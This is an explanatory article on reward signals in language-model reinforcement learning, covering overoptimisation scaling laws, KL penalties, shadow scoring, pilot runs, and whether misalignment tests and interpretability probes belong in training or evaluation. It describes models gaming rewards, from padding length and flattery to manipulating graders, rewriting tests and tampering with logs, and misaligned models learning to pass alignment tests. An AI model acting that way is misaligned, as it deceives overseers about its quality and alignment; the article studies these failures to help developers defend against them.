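# Introducing new reward and scoring signals in AI training without models gaming them

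## What is a reward signal, and why does training on it make it less accurate?

Developers build a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a huge collection of documents. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions or an agent that carries out tasks. In part of post-training, the model learns to imitate good answers supplied by people or older models. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own outputs and a score determines which kinds of output become more common. A reward signal is any score used in this way.

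It is usually too expensive to check whether every output of a training run is what the developer wants, such as a correct proof, sound medical advice, or code that a colleague could maintain. Developers therefore score outputs with a proxy, a measurable stand-in. A proxy can agree closely with careful human judgement when a developer tests it, but much less closely once a model has trained on it, even though the proxy is the same. The outputs are different because training has moved the model towards whatever scores highly, including outputs that score highly by mistake.

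### One round of training

Each round of reinforcement learning starts from a prompt. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several complete attempts at it, called rollouts, and one or more reward signals score each rollout. An update then adjusts the model's weights to make outputs like the high-scoring rollouts more likely and those like the low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI describes its post-training this way, and adds that the set of reward signals and their relative weighting shape how the finished model behaves.

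The update depends on how the scores of different outputs compare. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a common algorithm called GRPO, with 16 attempts, or rollouts, per prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts at a maths problem score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct attempts enter the update as +1 and the wrong ones as −1. If all four score 1, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Errors in the signal therefore matter when they change which outputs score higher than others. A signal that is too generous by the same amount on every output does no harm, because subtracting the average removes the constant.

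### Kinds of signal

A verifier is a fixed program that checks an answer, for instance by running unit tests on code or comparing a mathematical answer with a known result. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that a verifier needs a problem with a checkable answer and typically judges only the final answer. A correct answer reached by bad reasoning therefore scores as well as one reached by good reasoning.

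A reward model is a second neural network, trained to score outputs. People (or another model) compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns scores that reproduce those picks. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that an answer with score a beats an answer with score b with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)). Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Some reward models score a whole solution and others score every step. Liu and colleagues report that step-level models are often better at picking the best of several finished answers, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where the model being trained sometimes exploits them severely, perhaps because their scores are noisier.

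A grader is a language model that a developer prompts, often with a rubric, to score an output or a whole transcript. In Yang and colleagues' set-up, the grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the combined weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. With three criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and last earns 0.7.

User feedback, such as a thumbs-up in a chat window, comes from people using the finished product. It is plentiful and records whether someone liked a reply at that moment. This kind of signal was at issue in OpenAI's troubled GPT-4o update of 2025.

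Most large training runs combine several of these signals, commonly as a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. The weights determine how much of one score training will give up to gain another. With a weight of 1 on correctness and 0.2 on tone, a change that lowers correctness by 0.1 and raises tone by 0.6 increases the total by 0.02, so training will favor it. A signal that gives all the rollouts for a prompt the same score has no influence on that prompt, whatever its weight. The weights can also change during training. For example, DeepSeek added a preference score to the training of its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 only towards the end.

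*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes every one of these signals as lossy compression, because each reduces a complex objective to one number and quite different behaviours get the same number. Its example is a flawed evaluator that gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

### Goodhart's law, measured

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote about the general principle in 1975 in connection with British monetary policy. It is usually worded today as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In AI training, reward hacking, or gaming, occurs when a model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to measure. Overoptimisation is a related condition in which training has continued after higher proxy scores stopped corresponding to better real quality.

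Finding that point requires measuring true quality many times during a training run, and human ratings are too expensive for that. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the one it scored higher in each pair as the winner. Gao and colleagues used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and used the gold model to measure how true quality changed. The policies were versions of GPT-3 that are very small by today's standards, so the results are best read as early findings that later work has had to check.

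They optimized against the proxy in two ways, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model. It draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. One test question asked what is full of holes but still holds water. With a small proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for a single question are erratic, and at 30,000 samples the top answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored fairly high. Averages over many questions give smooth curves.

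The horizontal axis of those curves is a distance. KL divergence measures how far a policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. For an output that the new policy produces, take the natural logarithm of its probability under the new policy, subtract the logarithm of its probability under the old one, and average over many outputs. The unit is the nat. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated it as log n − (n − 1)/n. (Strictly this is an upper bound, as Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes.) Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that true reward, set to zero for the starting model, followed

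- d(α − βd) under best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to each experiment. Roughly, α is how fast optimisation pays at first and β is how fast the proxy's mistakes eat the gain. Neither formula comes from theory. Gao and colleagues tried several forms and kept the ones that fitted. The best-of-n formula did pass a real test, though: they chose it on data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it still held at n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula is shakier close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

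A worked example shows the shape. The coefficients here are invented for the arithmetic: α = 1 and β = 0.25, under best-of-n.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| about 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| about 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

True reward peaks at d = α/2β, which is 2, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Best-of-n always keeps the sample with the highest proxy score, so the average proxy score cannot fall in this table, and a developer watching only the proxy would see uninterrupted progress. The true reward curve is fairly flat near its peak. Stopping at 1,000 samples instead of 148 reduces the gain by 5%, and 10 samples are enough to get most of it.

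Under the reinforcement learning formula, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. The coefficients do not carry over from one method to the other. The invented pair of coefficients above would put the reinforcement learning peak at a d of about 20, or a KL of about 400 nats. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar effect, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare different methods.

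Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of β, but under reinforcement learning α hardly depended on the proxy's size. The formula therefore gives good and bad proxies nearly the same true reward at d = 1, where the logarithm is zero, and the difference between them grows as d increases from there.

### Why the score and the quality come apart

Gao and colleagues sorted the causes using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy. The mildest cause is random noise. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves. Selecting high scores then favors both quality and lucky errors, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above the mean is, on average, only 1 point above the mean in true quality. The proxy exaggerates the improvement, but with this kind of noise, selecting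 higher scores never lowers average true quality.

The decline therefore needs another explanation, and Gao and colleagues favour the view that the policy starts to produce answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, for example, the reward model would learn to reward length without limit, and the error would not show until the policy produced answers far longer than any in those comparisons. They think β mostly captures this effect. A larger reward model generalises better, so on this account it should have a smaller β, which is what they found.

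A reward signal also becomes less accurate when it rewards something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and training then produces long answers that aren't informative. In the experiments, this effect would have looked much like noise.

Manheim and Garrabrant's remaining category is a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. They also defined their gold model's scores as the truth, so their experiments left out the problem that human raters can prefer answers that only look right.

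### The KL penalty

If distance from the starting model causes the trouble, an obvious remedy is to penalize that distance, and developers commonly do. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) defines the reward for an output as its reward-model score minus λ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the starting model. (Most papers call this coefficient β, but it is unrelated to the β in the curves above.) Training then favors moving further from the starting model only while the gain in reward-model score exceeds the added penalty.

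Gao and colleagues found that, in their runs, the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whether or not a KL penalty had slowed it down. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping early. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores at a given distance. They cautioned that the result could be sensitive to their settings. A more basic problem is that a small, targeted change to the policy can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little to the KL divergence.

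Later results on the penalty are mixed. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which dropping it improved results in training with verifiers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that weakening the penalty during a run worked better than holding it fixed. Periodically resetting the reference model worked better still; the penalty then measures divergence from a more recent policy. Some of the disagreement may come from implementation. Training code has to estimate the divergence from samples, and according to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), an estimate that is correct on average can still bias the updates to the model's weights, sometimes badly enough to make training collapse.

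### What later work confirmed and changed

The same rise and fall has also appeared in set-ups very different from the original. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with GPT-4's verdicts used as the gold score. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school-level maths problems first rises and then falls as best-of-n draws more samples.

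The closest modern replication is the rubric experiment by Yang and colleagues. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a cheap grader. Every 20 steps, they had both that grader and a stronger, much more expensive one score the model's answers on a separate benchmark. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell 22 points from its peak. The stronger grader serves as the gold standard but is again a model, so the absolute scores mean little by themselves. The divergence is harder to dismiss, because a grader that was merely too strict would lower all its scores by a constant amount, which could not turn a rise into a fall. Yang and colleagues concede that the same divergence could appear if the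 stronger grader's mistakes grew as the policy changed. In response, they point to the template-like answers that the policy had drifted into.

The 2022 work found little about the amount of data except that more is better and that reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a formula for how the budget should depend on the amount of data, and a reason for it. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers. If true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of 2M answers lies about σ√(2 log 2M) above the average, and no training method can gain more than that from the data. A budget of K nats also limits the gain to at most σ√(2K). The smaller limit applies, so the sensible budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons,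 and doubling that number justifies only about 0.7 nats more.

Aouad and colleagues ran experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Peak true reward did track √log M closely, although plain log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. √log M grows by only about 40% over that 500-fold increase in data, so extra comparisons help, but it takes a great many to make room for more training. The experiments did not test the formula with human preferences or actual policy training, so its value for a real run remains an open question.

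Later evidence gives less support to the finding on policy size. Gao and colleagues compared only two policies, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and saw true reward peak at almost the same distance for both. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that larger models hack less when they handle images as well as text, though at 32 billion parameters the hacking rate was still 11.9% in even the mildest setting. The two papers measure different things, and neither covers models as large as those laboratories now deploy.

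True reward often rises and then falls as a model is optimised against an imperfect proxy. Developers should expect this decline, though it does not seem to be inevitable. Wang and colleagues call it a structural guarantee, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. Wahi reads the second analysis more narrowly, and seems right to argue that under its stated conditions true reward may also improve throughout, decline from the outset, or dip and then recover. Knowing that the proxy is imperfect is not enough to tell which will happen. For example, a proxy that equals true quality plus a constant is wrong about every output, yet optimising it does no damage. Where a decline begins depends on which errors the signal makes and whether training can reach the outputs where it makes them.

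### Stages in the life of a signal

A developer with a new signal therefore has to decide how strongly to optimise for it, and when. The names used below for the options come from software releases, where engineers run new code alongside the old before letting users depend on it. No laboratory has published a standard sequence for introducing reward signals.

1. Offline test: developers run the signal on a fixed collection of outputs whose quality they already know, and count how often the signal gets it right. No model trains on it.
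2. Shadow scoring: the signal scores rollouts from a live training run and the system logs the results, but the reward ignores them. The outputs shift as training proceeds under other signals, so this tests more than a fixed collection can.
3. Pass/fail check: the score still stays out of the reward, but a bad result can block a model version from going further. This already applies a little pressure, because choosing among versions by a score is a form of best-of-n.
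4. Binding use at low weight: the signal enters the reward and starts to change the model, with other signals dominating.
5. Full weight: the signal counts for as much as the developer intends it to.
6. Replacement: a retrained or different signal takes over, or the developer withdraws the old one without a successor.

A signal may skip stages, move back to an earlier one, or stay at the third for good.

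## What can be tested before a new signal affects training?

Before using a new signal to train the model that will ship, a developer can check it against human labels, use it to pick the best of several answers, log its scores during a live training run, or train a smaller model on it in a short pilot run. These trials are listed roughly in order of the resources they need. The first three mostly catch signals that are plainly bad. Only the pilot run tests whether a signal stays reliable when a model trains on it, and it uses a smaller model than the one that will ship. A live A/B test, in which users try two versions of a finished model, comes too late because one version has already trained on the signal.

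### Agreement with human labels

The test that needs the least compute uses a fixed set of prompts, each with several answers and a label for the best one. The signal scores every answer, and its ranking accuracy is the share of prompts on which it scores the labelled answer highest. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark of this kind, with 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, maths, safety and three other areas. Most prompts have one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% on them. An 8-billion-parameter reward model completes the benchmark in about 8 minutes, so a developer can rerun it after every change.

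A high score means the signal can separate good answers from bad ones of a familiar kind. A score near 100% is unlikely when the labels record people's tastes. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from anonymous models. The best combination of judges matched the user's choice only 69% of the time.

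Accuracy also doesn't show why the signal preferred an answer. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. A grader correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but its stated reason is that the sympathetic reply has bullet points. A model trained on that grader may learn to write bullet points.

Lai and colleagues took two graders whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks and used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one model kept improving on outside tests while the other collapsed. The grader used in the run that collapsed had given a wrong reason for 37% to 62% of its correct verdicts, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20% to 40% for the other grader.

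This is a useful warning about relying on accuracy, but weaker evidence for checking reasons instead. Two graders can differ in many ways, and a grader's written reason may not be what produced its verdict. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the graders' reasons matched them. Its own error rate on this test was under 6%, lower than any other model's, as one would expect if it favours its own way of reasoning, though Lai and colleagues checked its judgements against those of human annotators.

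A conventional reward model outputs a score without any reasons that developers could inspect. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A fixed test set would expose this flaw only if it paired good answers without apologies with bad answers that contain them. Developers can write such pairs for flaws they already suspect, such as favoring long or flattering answers. When a grader compares two answers, developers should also run each comparison in both orders, since Liu and colleagues report that order matters most when the answers are close in quality.

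### Best-of-n selection

In the next trial, the developer uses the signal to choose the best of n new answers from the current model, and people or a stronger grader compare the chosen answer with one drawn at random. Repeating this for larger n shows how the quality of the chosen answers changes as selection gets stronger. If quality keeps rising, the answers the signal scores highest are better, at least among those the model already writes. If it rises and then falls, the developer has found overoptimisation without training anything.

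Frick and colleagues drew these curves for up to 32 answers on five benchmarks with checkable answers. On one coding benchmark, many reward models showed overoptimisation within 32 answers, which is a reason to draw a separate curve for each kind of task.

A curve that doesn't fall is less reassuring, because best-of-n applies little pressure. By the formula given earlier, keeping the best of 16 answers shifts the outputs by at most 1.8 nats, and keeping the best of 32 shifts them by at most 2.5. Frick and colleagues say that using 32 answers shifts the outputs about as much as PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Even if that is right, Gao and colleagues' warning against comparing methods by KL still applies.

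Best-of-n is also unlikely to reveal rare exploits. If the current model uses some trick once in 10,000 answers, a trial with 1,000 prompts and 16 answers each would contain one or two examples, too few to move an average. A training run of 1,000 steps, with 256 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, would contain about 400 even if the trick stayed that rare. Training would also make the trick more common, because each high-scoring example makes the next one more likely.

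### How well do offline scores predict training results?

Scores on some benchmarks predict best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers on seven sets of tasks. The linear correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its picks was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) found the same tendency for its own benchmark in code and maths. But Liu and colleagues cite a study in which rank correlations between the original RewardBench and best-of-n results ranged from −0.4 to 0.4.

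Reinforcement learning is another matter. Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter model, from the open Tulu family, with PPO. It averaged 54.1 on a set of nine tasks before this training. Five of the 17 show the pattern:

| Reward model | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from a different model family | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
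| Same family, matching prompts | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Same family, different prompts | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Same family, matching prompts, trained too hard | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Same family, trained on reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The last two columns average different tasks, so they can't be compared. The reward model with the best benchmark score also made the best picks, but training on it barely improved the policy. Training on one that scored 23 points lower raised the policy's score by 6 points. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the reward model and the training run. A reward model trains a policy badly if it was built from a different line of models than the policy, or if its training prompts differ from those used in the run.

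The nine reward models with no mismatch or deliberate flaw had benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained on them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The benchmark was therefore useful for identifying terrible reward models but almost useless for ranking decent ones. Excluding the three deliberately bad models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result across the other 14 is about −0.7. That figure depends heavily on which reward models Malik and colleagues chose to include, but it shows the danger of simply picking the top model on a leaderboard. They also reported the best checkpoint from each run, so their results don't show any later decline.

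Frick and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with nine reward models. Chatbot Arena users compared the trained models' responses, casting 12,190 votes. A reward model's accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of how users ranked the model trained with it. The researchers report a 77% correlation between their overall benchmark and the user rankings. For the original RewardBench, the correlation among these top reward models was negative. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because training can exploit any weakness. Four of the nine trained models did no better with users than the original Llama, and the lowest-ranked one was trained with the largest reward model, which had 340 billion parameters.

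With nine data points, though, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.77 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. These pairs were chosen before training began, so the policy had no chance to search for new outputs that the reward model overrated. They acknowledge that online methods such as PPO may behave differently. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive link between accuracy and policy performance.

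One problem with accuracy is that it counts every mistake equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show mathematically that mistakes can affect training differently. Scoring a bad answer too highly can lead the policy towards it, but mis-scoring a below-average answer usually does no harm if the score stays below average. Some errors even help. When a mediocre answer is common and an excellent one is rare, a policy trained on perfectly accurate scores can get stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time, and scoring that answer too low helps the policy move away from it. Shang and colleagues devised versions of ranking accuracy that weight mistakes by the harm they do. These usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

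Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Liu and colleagues describe work showing that the spread of scores a reward model gives to the current policy's outputs affects how fast and how well training goes. A very accurate reward model may still train a policy poorly if it gives every output nearly the same score.

### The test set comes from the old policy

A test set has to use answers that exist before the new signal has changed the policy. Training will then move the policy towards outputs that the signal has never scored, and Gao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both argue that even a good proxy becomes unreliable on such outputs.

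Even crude changes to the answers can lower a reward model's accuracy. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a reward model was right 72.3% of the time on familiar material and 65.7% of the time after the experimenters replaced some words in the answers at random. Translating the prompts into other languages lowered its accuracy by only about 2 points. Random word changes are a poor imitation of training, because a policy under training moves towards whatever the signal overrates. Its mistakes should therefore be worse for the developer than random ones.

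Developers can at least test a new signal on recent answers. Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that preference training is more robust when the data comes from the model being trained or a close relative, but adds that the need for such data is not well documented. The source of the answers also matters in testing. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text written by the model they were built from, so a test set drawn from a single model would give some signals an unfair advantage.

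Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy with a single prompt, that wrong scores barely affect training if the starting model almost never produces the outputs that receive them. This guarantee offers little protection in a long run, because the maximum starting probability it allows for those outputs shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

### Shadow scoring

Shadow scoring gives the new signal fresher material, the rollouts of a live run, while keeping it out of the reward. A full trial would go roughly like this:

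1. Freeze the new signal, including its prompt and rubric, so that a change in its scores reflects a change in the policy.
2. Score all the rollouts for a sample of prompts at every step, and store those scores beside the ones in force.
3. Within each group of rollouts, work out which ones the new signal would have made more likely.
4. Send the rollouts on which the signals disagree to people or a stronger grader.
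5. Repeat the comparison at intervals, and watch for accuracy that falls or scores that bunch together as the policy changes.

For step 3, take four attempts at a coding problem, with invented scores. GRPO's comparison within the group gives the push that each signal would apply:

| Attempt | Unit tests | New grader | Push from tests | Push from grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | +1 | +1.4 |
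| B | 1 | 0.5 | +1 | −0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | −1 | +0.2 |
| D | 0 | 0.2 | −1 | −1.4 |

The tests and the grader agree about A and D, so somebody should read B and C. B may have passed by recognising the test inputs, in which case the grader has caught gaming that the tests missed. Or B may be correct but terse, and the grader gives higher scores to long comments. The agreement rate is the same in both cases. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the grader is useful, since a signal that always agrees with the tests adds nothing to them.

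The trial has gone well if the signal stays accurate as the policy changes, gives a range of scores within each group, and is right in most disagreements. The trial also reveals mundane but serious problems, such as a grader that times out on long transcripts.

Shadow scoring can't show what happens once the policy is trained to raise the new score. This makes it less informative than the similar test in software, where engineers run new code silently beside the old and users behave the same way whichever version answers them. A policy's outputs depend on which signals are in the reward, so a new signal can fail soon after it is added, even if months of logs showed no problems.

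There is little published evidence about how laboratories use shadow scoring for new rewards, and it is hard to say how often a signal that passes a shadow trial is then introduced successfully. The rubric experiment by Yang and colleagues comes close to shadow scoring, since the stronger grader that revealed the decline had no influence on training. It shows that a signal kept out of training can be a useful check, which is one argument for never training on it. It doesn't show how well the stronger grader would have worked as the reward.

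### Pilot runs

A pilot run puts the new signal in the reward, but for a smaller model and a shorter time. The developer trains one copy with the signal and one without, then compares them using something that neither trained on, such as human ratings or a stronger grader. Simple statistics, such as answer length, also help. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar comparison, in which reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters were each used to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. With the smallest reward model, the policy tended to raise its score by writing longer answers. With the largest, answer length stayed much steadier, and accuracy on a competition maths test was about 3% higher. On coding tests, the choice of reward model made less than 1% difference. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not always produce better results, and their susceptibility to hacking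 mattered more.

If the pilot model improves on independent measures, the signal has held up under at least some real optimisation. In Lai and colleagues' comparison, training an 8-billion-parameter model revealed a difference between two graders that had scored level on three benchmarks.

However, the pilot has to run long enough for problems to appear. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a 200-step pilot would have looked successful, because the decline began around step 240.

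A different starting model can also change the result. Shang and colleagues found that giving credit for partly correct answers can hold training back when the policy is much more likely to produce those than fully correct ones. On hard problems, this may be true of a small model but not a larger one. A pilot can therefore lead developers to reject a signal that would have worked well at full scale, or to accept one that won't.

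### Exploits that depend on capability

An exploit that the pilot model can't find is more worrying. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested agents in four reinforcement learning environments with flawed rewards, varying their capability through model size, action precision, observation noise and training length. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. In some cases, agents past a capability threshold began to behave differently and true reward dropped sharply. A developer who had tested only agents below the threshold could have seen a smooth, healthy trend and badly misjudged how a more capable agent would behave.

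Those agents were not language models, and the results for language models are less consistent. Gao and colleagues found almost the same peak for their two policy sizes, and the 2026 work on models that handle images found less hacking in larger ones. Lai and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter policy collapsed under a grader four times its size, so a policy can fail even when it is smaller than its grader.

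These findings may be compatible if some exploits take more skill than others. Wang and colleagues sort exploits by what they target, and argue that as policies become more capable, they move from surface features such as length and flattery, to fabricating reasoning and manipulating the grader, and then to rewriting tests or tampering with logs. A small model can write longer answers or apologise more, but it may be unable to find the file that holds the tests, or to edit it without breaking the program. If that is right, pilots on small models should be fairly good at catching simple exploits but poor at catching those that need planning or skill with tools. Running pilots at several sizes helps, but given the thresholds Pan and colleagues report, a steady trend across those sizes cannot rule out a sudden change in the full-sized model.

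## Should a signal be used for training or kept for checking?

A signal that has passed these trials can be used in the reward or kept out of it to check the trained model. It can't do both well, because a model trained on a signal may score high only because it has learned to fool that signal. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay, therefore recommends dividing the signals between training and evaluation. People disagree about how to divide them and how long a signal kept for checking stays trustworthy.

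### Discarding models that fail

The AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that checking a model with a signal differs from training on it in kind, not just in degree. His example is a test for misalignment, which means that a model pursues something other than what its developers intend. A developer has a list of training ideas, each with a 10% chance of producing an aligned model. The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. It is also easy to circumvent, because for any misaligned model that fails, there is another with almost the same weights that is also misaligned but passes.

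Suppose the developer trains the model with an added penalty for failing the test. A small change to the weights can avoid the penalty, so the finished model passes, but the chance that it is aligned probably stays near 10%. This is MacDermott's judgement about how training would go, and the set-up doesn't strictly imply it.

Now suppose the developer trains without the test, runs it once at the end, throws away any model that fails and starts again with another idea. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 also pass, so half of the models that pass are aligned.

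MacDermott gives the analogy of a donor who wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker and tests people by asking them to translate one phrase. If the donor stops strangers in the street, the first person to get it right probably does speak French. But if the donor puts the phrase on a poster with the prize, anyone can look up the translation before claiming the money.

Discarding models is expensive. Only 18% of the models pass, so the developer needs about 5.6 training runs on average to get one that does, and it is as likely to be misaligned as aligned. A second test, equally accurate and with independent mistakes, would pass 81 of the 90 aligned models and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A model that passed both tests would have a 90% chance of being aligned, but the average number of runs needed to get one would double to about 11. Developers could save money by repeating only the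 post-training, though runs that share a pretrained model are more likely to share its faults.

The method also depends on having a decent test and decent ideas. In a bad case MacDermott gives, 1% of models are aligned and the test passes them only twice as often as misaligned ones, so a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. He claims only that a developer who detects misalignment has an option besides halting development and training against the detector, and that the value of this option depends on how many models are aligned and how well the test distinguishes them.

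### Training ideas that fail together

The arithmetic treats every new run as an independent draw with the same 10% chance. One reader of MacDermott's argument objected that the ideas are probably correlated, since many of them would work if alignment is easy and almost none would if it is hard.

In an extreme version, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first run still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first run fails and the second passes, the chance is 10%. If the first pass comes on the third run, it is about 1%, because two failures are strong evidence that none of the ideas work. A developer who keeps going until a model passes will eventually get a pass whether or not the ideas work, so the final model is aligned 10% of the time, the same as with no test.

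The truth is presumably between these extremes. The reply in that discussion was that discarding runs helps only when some ideas work and others don't, and that even if alignment is easy, it's unlikely that every idea will work. That seems a fair defence of the method, but it means the number of discarded runs is part of the result. We shouldn't have the same confidence in a model that passed on the first attempt as in one that passed on the ninth, even if their scores are identical.

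A longer reply to MacDermott suggests that developers run the test on throwaway models, use the failures to learn which training methods tend to produce bad models, and drop those methods. This is surely more efficient than retraining blindly until a model happens to pass. But it also lets the test influence how later models are trained, which weakens the test as a check, as the last part of this section describes.

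### What training on the test might gain

According to the same reply, there may not be a clean line between training signals and checks. Nearly everything in an ordinary training objective correlates somewhat with good behaviour, so the objective is already a mixture of proxies for alignment. On this view, developers always train on some proxies and choose which others to hold back.

The reply sets out the trade-off with Bayes' rule in odds form:

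odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (chance an aligned model passes ÷ chance a misaligned model passes)

In MacDermott's example, the test multiplies odds of 1 to 9 by 9, which makes them even. Training on the test pushes the ratio in brackets towards 1, because almost every model then passes. But it might also improve the odds before the test, if some of the training produces models that really are better. If training on the test made 60% of models aligned, the developer would do better than the 50% achieved by discarding models that fail, and would need one run instead of an average of 5.6.

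In MacDermott's example, that gain is impossible because the test is so easy to circumvent. According to the reply, a nearby way to cheat doesn't settle what training will do, since the rest of the objective matters too. A 1-unit bonus for passing the test changes little if the other signals already score the disguised model 10 units lower than the alternatives, but it can decide the outcome if they score them all the same. Timing may also matter. A finished model might be able to fool a test that it couldn't have fooled early in training, so training on the test early could steer the model in a good direction before it is able to cheat.

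Money also affects the choice. In MacDermott's example, a developer who can afford only three runs has a 55% chance of seeing all three models fail. If that happened, the developer would have to ship a failed model or ship nothing, so they might reasonably prefer whatever gives the first model the best chance.

Neither argument gives a general rule. MacDermott's is strongest when training runs are cheap and the test is easy to fool, as with a short round of post-training checked by a language-model grader. Training on a test can be better, as in the reply's examples, but those are thought experiments. To decide whether to train on a test or keep it for checking a real model, a developer would need to know how often training produces a misaligned model and how often such a model passes the test, and nobody has good estimates of either.

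### Which signals to hold back

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, started a related argument with *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. One of its tools is a probe, a small classifier used to look for signs of lying, for example, in the model's internal activity. Many safety researchers want to keep such tools out of training so they remain available for audits.

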